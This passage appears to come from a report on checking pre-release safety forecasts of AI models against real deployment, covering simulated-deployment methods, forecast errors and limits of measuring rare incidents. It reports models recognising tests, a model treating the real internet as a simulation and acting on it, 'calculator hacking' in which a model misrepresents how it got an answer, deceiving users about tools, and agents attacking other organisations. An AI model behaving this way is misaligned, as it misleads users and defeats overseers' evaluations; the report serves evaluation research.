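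During the actual incident, Mythos 5 concluded that the real internet was a simulation and acted on that conclusion. Many training tasks are simulations, which may incline a model to assume it is in one when the evidence is unclear. If so, an analyst who excluded every run in which the model called the environment fake would discard the behaviour that caused the incident. AISI also regards recognition of the simulation as the main limitation of its September result.

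### Forecasts checked against deployment

Tests before release have missed some of the most serious behaviour. Anthropic's audits gave no warning of its four incidents. The company carried out a 24-hour review of the earlier Mythos Preview before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only during that monitored use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

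OpenAI has tried to forecast behaviour from real conversations instead of written tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another AI model grades the replies, and the share that contains a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast. After release, the researchers grade the new model's real conversations in the same way.

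Simulating deployment largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of those from traditional tests, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the frequency of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. They fixed the forecasts before seeing the real counts, although they had updated the method after the model's release. At least one set of published forecasts has therefore been properly checked against deployment.

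The results are mixed. Across three releases, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. But some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so a forecaster who knew only which kinds were common would also achieve a high correlation. A harder test is whether the forecasts are more accurate than assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

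| Change in the real rate from the previous model | Kinds of misbehaviour | Simulation closer than the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 times | 9 | 3 |
| At least 1.5 times | 11 | 8 |
| All | 20 | 11 |

Overall, the simulation was not significantly better than the old rate as a forecast. It was better where the rate had changed substantially, which is where a company most needs a forecast, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much. More than half of the rates in the table changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, so such rates go out of date quickly.

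The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real computing environments. Changes in what users asked mattered less. Without the technical differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because developers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do.

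But the check covers single replies in ChatGPT and excludes business customers and programming agents. OpenAI also says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The 20 attempts per million tasks in the example, or one in 50,000, would be common enough to measure, but the single loss would be too rare.

OpenAI has extended the method to programming agents by replaying 120,000 of its employees' sessions with GPT-5.4. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses so that the replays could not affect real systems. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. This tests the accuracy of the simulation, but not whether the method can forecast a new model's rates. GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

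No one seems to have yet forecast how often deployed agents will attack other organisations and then checked the forecast against what the agents did. Replaying 120,000 sessions would not be enough to make such a forecast. Even if GPT-5.5 had attempted no attacks in those sessions, the 95% upper limit from the rule of three would be 25 attempts per million sessions, which is more than the 20 in the example.
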